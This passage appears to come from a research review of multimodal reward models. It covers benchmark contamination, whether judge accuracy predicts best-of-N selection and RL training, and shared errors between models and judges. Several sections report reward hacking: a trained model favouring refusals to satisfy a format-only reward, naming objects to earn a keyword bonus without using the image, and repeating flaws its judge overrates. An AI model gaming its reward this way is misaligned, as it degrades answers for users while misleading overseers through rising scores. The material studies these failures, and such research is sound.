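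BaseReward looks like an exception, with 81.8% listed for reasoning and 68.6% for general requests, but these two labels may be swapped. The paper swaps them for R1-Reward between two of its tables.

### Gains that do not carry over

Zhang and colleagues trained models on single datasets and found that the gains can be narrow. A model trained only on RLAIF-V scored 92.4% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, but 55.4% on reasoning and 49.2% on the general-preference pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as guessing.

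Chen, Yao and colleagues removed the exact overlap, so their results are the best evidence on whether it is responsible. They trained six models on about 142,000 public preference pairs, without the new tree-search examples. The table gives accuracy before and after, excluding the social-bias pairs in Multimodal RewardBench.

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
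| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 39.9% → 72.6% | 57.0% → 62.3% | 45.7% → 44.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 51.1% → 75.6% | 63.3% → 66.1% | 47.3% → 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 55.3% → 70.1% | 56.2% → 59.9% | 46.0% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 61.8% → 75.9% | 63.0% → 64.8% | 50.0% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 63.9% → 77.2% | 65.7% → 65.4% | 50.8% → 53.5% |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 75.9% → 81.6% | 62.3% → 63.5% | 48.0% → 51.2% |

The average gain after training is 17.5 points on VL-RewardBench, 2.4 on Multimodal RewardBench and 2.0 on M-JudgeBench. The trained LLaVA-1.6 7B beats GPT-4o by almost 7 points on VL-RewardBench but still trails it by 10 points on Multimodal RewardBench. Its M-JudgeBench score is slightly lower than before training.

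If all the test questions were removed from the training data, the models' gains can't come from having seen them. But the remaining training pairs come from the same datasets as many of the test pairs, so the models may have learned what rejected answers in those datasets typically look like. They may also have become better at detecting hallucinations, which the other two benchmarks test less. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the trained models on new hallucination pairs, made by a different method and with different answering models.

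Some of the rise reflects better judging. The training data in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* share no prompts with the benchmarks and only 0.1% of their images with Multimodal RewardBench. The paper's best model still beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench by 6.6 points, or 3.6 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its margin on Multimodal RewardBench was too small to confirm without about 13 times as many pairs.

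R1-Reward and Proxy-GRM show that training can also produce large gains on Multimodal RewardBench. Part of their lead comes from the benchmark's social-bias pairs, on which R1-Reward scored 99.6%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* attributes its own models' results on those pairs to answer length, so they may be a poor measure of fairness. Without those pairs, R1-Reward still leads GPT-4o, 80.1% to 72.6%. On M-JudgeBench, R1-Reward scored 44.5%, above its base model's 39.6% but below GPT-4o's 49.6%.

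## Whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness

Developers who choose a judge by its benchmark score assume that the benchmark has predictive validity, meaning that judges that score higher on it also select better answers or train better models. Researchers have found strong correlations between benchmark scores and the quality of the selected answers, though mostly by comparing six or seven judges at a time. There is less evidence about training, and benchmark accuracy seems to predict its results less well.

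### Selecting the best of several answers

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and only one is right. A judge picks the winner in a knockout tournament, and it prefers the right answer to a wrong one 80% of the time. The right answer has to win two rounds, so the judge selects it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, compared with 25% for a random pick. A judge that is right in 60% of comparisons selects it in 36% of cases. With eight answers and three rounds, the 80% judge selects the right answer in 51% of cases and the 60% judge in 22%, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

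In best-of-N sampling, the judge makes no difference if all the answers are right or all are wrong, so the gain depends on the model that writes the answers as well as on the judge.

### Six judges on MMMU-Pro

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench predicts how much a model's accuracy improves when the judge chooses among its answers. Qwen2-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B each wrote eight answers per question on MMMU-Pro, and six judges chose among them by comparing pairs. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and improvement was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's.

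Both correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only six judges. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Fisher's transformation, are about 0.58 to 0.99 and 0.40 to 0.99. The link is probably real, but it could be moderate. The second correlation also adds less evidence than it seems to, because it comes from the same six judges as the first.

MMMU-Pro is also one of the two sources of the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench, so a judge that is good at MMMU-Pro questions scores higher on both of the measures being correlated. Li and colleagues could have checked the effect of this overlap by recalculating the correlations without the MMMU-Pro pairs.

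General ability may also explain part of the correlation, because a model that can solve a question can choose the answer that matches its own. This hardly matters to a developer choosing between general-purpose models, since the stronger one is the better choice either way. It matters more for small models trained as judges. Some of them gained far more on VL-RewardBench than on other benchmarks, so the correlation may not hold for them.

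### Four tests of Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues ran a broader version of the experiment, with one outside test for each of their four tasks: GenAI-Bench for generated images, GEdit-Bench for edits, ISG-Bench for answers that mix text and images, and EMMA for reasoning. On each test, a stronger and a weaker model generated eight candidates per prompt, and seven judges chose among them in knockout tournaments. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised the image generator FLUX's score from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench and GPT-4o's from 32% to 45% on EMMA.

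All eight correlations with benchmark accuracy were above 0.8. With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97, so any single correlation is weak evidence. Eight high correlations across four different tests are more convincing, although they all come from the same seven judges.

Hu and colleagues also dealt with the overlap problem by removing the ISG-Bench pairs from their benchmark before calculating that correlation. They excluded GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because other benchmarks often use these models as evaluators. Even so, if another model scores the selected image, a high correlation may partly reflect preferences that models share but people don't.

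### When a stronger judge selects worse answers

GPT-4o was the best selector in Li and colleagues' experiment but a poor one in ViLBench, where Tu and colleagues found that stronger vision-language models do not always give better rewards. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers by weaker models, whereas Tu and colleagues had it score up to 16 of its own solutions from 1 to 5. ViLBench also compares a model's skill at selecting answers with its skill at solving problems, not with its accuracy on a judge benchmark, so it doesn't directly contradict the correlations above.

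Using a judge to select a model's answers can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. On MathVerse questions that give most of the information as text, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.9% to about 62%, averaged over seven judges. On questions that depend on the diagram, it lowered accuracy from 51.0% with the model's default answers to 49%.

Adding candidates can also lower accuracy, because each one is another answer the judge might overrate. When Tu and colleagues increased the number of solutions from 8 to 16 on ViLBench's own questions, average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points with all three untrained judges. It rose by 0.3 points with two models trained to score reasoning steps. These changes are small and could be partly due to chance.

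The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which tested small scalar reward models built on Qwen3-VL. Their benchmark accuracy did not predict how well they selected among 16 candidates. On a set of hard questions, the 2-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter version by 3.6 points, although it scored slightly lower on VL-RewardBench (66.9% against 68.2%). On MathVista and MMMU, taking the most common answer beat the reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

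These findings are compatible with the high correlations because a benchmark can separate weak judges from strong ones without helping to choose between two with nearly equal scores.

A further experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with them. A reward model was retrained on right and wrong outputs from the model whose answers it would judge, labelled by automatic checks. Compared with the captioning model's default output, the retrained version reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 points, while the earlier versions brought no improvement. Yet it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, the lowest of the three. The comparison favours the retrained model, because the automatic check used to measure the result also supplied many of the training labels. Still, a developer relying on VL-RewardBench would have rejected the most useful reward model for this task.

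### Why training is a harder test

In best-of-N sampling, a judge's mistake costs one answer, but reinforcement learning can teach the model to repeat it.

Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that the judge always mistakes for a strength. With eight candidates per question, a flawed answer turns up and wins about 0.8% of the time. Training can raise that share much further. A common objective is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

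original probability × e^(reward / β)

If flawed answers get a reward 0.5 higher than the others and β is 0.05, their odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and they make up 96% of the output. Real training usually stops well short of this point, but it moves the model in that direction.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that outside evaluators of multimodal models often become less reliable as training proceeds. A benchmark can miss this problem because its answers come from models other than the one being trained, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out.

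### Training with two multimodal reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B with two reward models that the main benchmarks rank in opposite order. BaseReward leads by about 10 points on VL-RewardBench, and R1-Reward leads by almost as much on Multimodal RewardBench. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours answers with above-average rewards. For comparison, they trained the model with an answer key, and with a combination that gives full reward when an answer matches the key and BaseReward's score otherwise. The table shows five of the nine results.

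| Reward in training | Hallucination | WildVision | LLaVA-Wild | MMBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.1 | 48.4 | 82.3 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 78.1 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 60.9 |
| Answer key | 46.3 | 46.4 | 80.3 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| Answer key and BaseReward | 47.5 | 54.0 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |

BaseReward leads R1-Reward by 0.5 to 2.6 points on seven results, but R1-Reward is slightly ahead on the other two, MMBench and MathVista, although Zhang and colleagues write that BaseReward is superior on all the tests. This ranking fits VL-RewardBench better, but the differences are much smaller than the 10-point gaps on the reward-model benchmarks, and two reward models are too few to show which benchmark better predicts training results.

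A reward model's accuracy in a benchmark category may not predict whether training with it improves performance on the same kind of task. The mathematics pairs in Multimodal RewardBench come from MathVista, and both reward models judge about 83% of them correctly, yet training with either one slightly lowered the MathVista score. A drop of less than a point may be noise, but neither model produced the improvement that its accuracy would suggest. Combining a reward model with an answer key did best or tied for best on eight of the nine results.

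Other multimodal evidence is also limited. Yang and colleagues' reward model had the highest average score among open models on six benchmarks, and they found that using it in GRPO substantially improved open-ended answers. This shows that a high-scoring reward model can work well in training, but not that a lower-scoring one would have done worse. MJ-Bench used six judges to fine-tune an image generator, and the results only loosely matched the judges' benchmark scores.

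An improvement after training doesn't prove that the judge caused it. In one experiment, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained a captioning model on pairs of its own outputs. The share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a reward model chose the better caption in each pair, and to 41.2% when the choice was random. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on the reward model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues did not include a random reward, so their results can't rule out a similar effect.

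### Rising reward, falling quality

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models on rewards they knew were imperfect. Most of these rewards came from simple rules rather than judges, but the experiments show how a model exploits a fault in its reward. One rule scored only the form of the output and favoured refusals. Under this rule, the 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose while its answers to safety-related questions got worse. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL 235B, classed 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking.

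Larger models hacked less. At 32 billion parameters, the hacking rate was 18.3%, but 54.9% of the answers were still worse than the ones given before reinforcement learning.

Better rewards helped more. When the rule also compared answers with a reference, the small model's rate fell to 25.5%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, because a model could earn the bonus by naming objects without using the image. On chart questions, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a vision-language judge checked the evidence instead.

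Yao and colleagues conclude that checking visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but their two comparisons use different tasks as well as different checks. In the chart experiment, the same 235B model was the judge during training and the evaluator afterwards, so part of the small improvement may come from the trained model learning to score well with that particular judge.

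### Evidence from text-only models

Studies of text-only reward models are larger and show the same contrast between selection and training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt and found that the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. Because the sample is large, the confidence interval is narrow, from about 0.82 to 0.91.

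Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train language models. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Results also dropped sharply when the reward model and the trained model had different starting points, even if the reward model had a top score. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, often failed to improve a Tulu 3 model, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

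Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so a moderate link remains possible. They used another reward model as a proxy for the true quality of the answers, though a GPT judge gave similar results.

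Shang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the fact that accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some affect training more than others. Misjudging an answer that the model almost never gives has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because a model that often writes vague captions and seldom precise ones may never learn to be precise if the vague ones earn a moderate reward. The researchers therefore stopped counting some harmless errors, which usually improved the correlation but left it weak. They also cite earlier work showing that training slows when a reward model gives all answers nearly the same score. Accuracy doesn't measure this because it considers only the order of the scores.

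*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also reports a weak positive link, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different language models. A more direct approach is to choose a benchmark's measures by how well they predict the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 measures in 12 domains with the results of full training runs, as rated by people on a public platform. Repeating this procedure with images would test the multimodal benchmarks far better than another best-of-N experiment.

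### A cycle of improvement or of shared errors

Li and colleagues suggest that vision-language models and judges could improve each other. A stronger model would make a better judge, which would select better data for training a still stronger model. They base this on the correlation between VL-RewardBench and MMMU-Pro and did not test the cycle itself. The correlation supports the idea that strong models select better answers, but it does not show that training on those answers keeps improving the judge.

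The opposite can happen if the model and the judge share errors. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are wrong. Ten contain errors that the judge catches 90% of the time, and ten contain errors that it never catches. Filtering leaves 91 answers, 11 of them wrong. The overall error rate falls from 20% to 12%, but the errors that the judge never catches rise from 10% to 11% of the data. Measured by the judge, errors would seem to have almost disappeared. A model trained on this set will tend to repeat the undetected errors, and if it becomes the next judge, it will probably miss them too.

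The results on VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs showed that judges share errors. Yao and colleagues also cite Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), who found that repeated rounds of RLHF can lead to what they call alignment collapse.

A cycle is safer if each round adds information the judge lacks, such as answer keys, automatic checks or human labels. This may be why Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining a reward model with an answer key. But outside checks also have gaps. The check for absent objects covers only a fixed list of object types, so a model could pass it and still get colours or positions wrong. Researchers could test the proposal by running several rounds with and without fresh human labels, then having people look for errors the judge had approved from the start.
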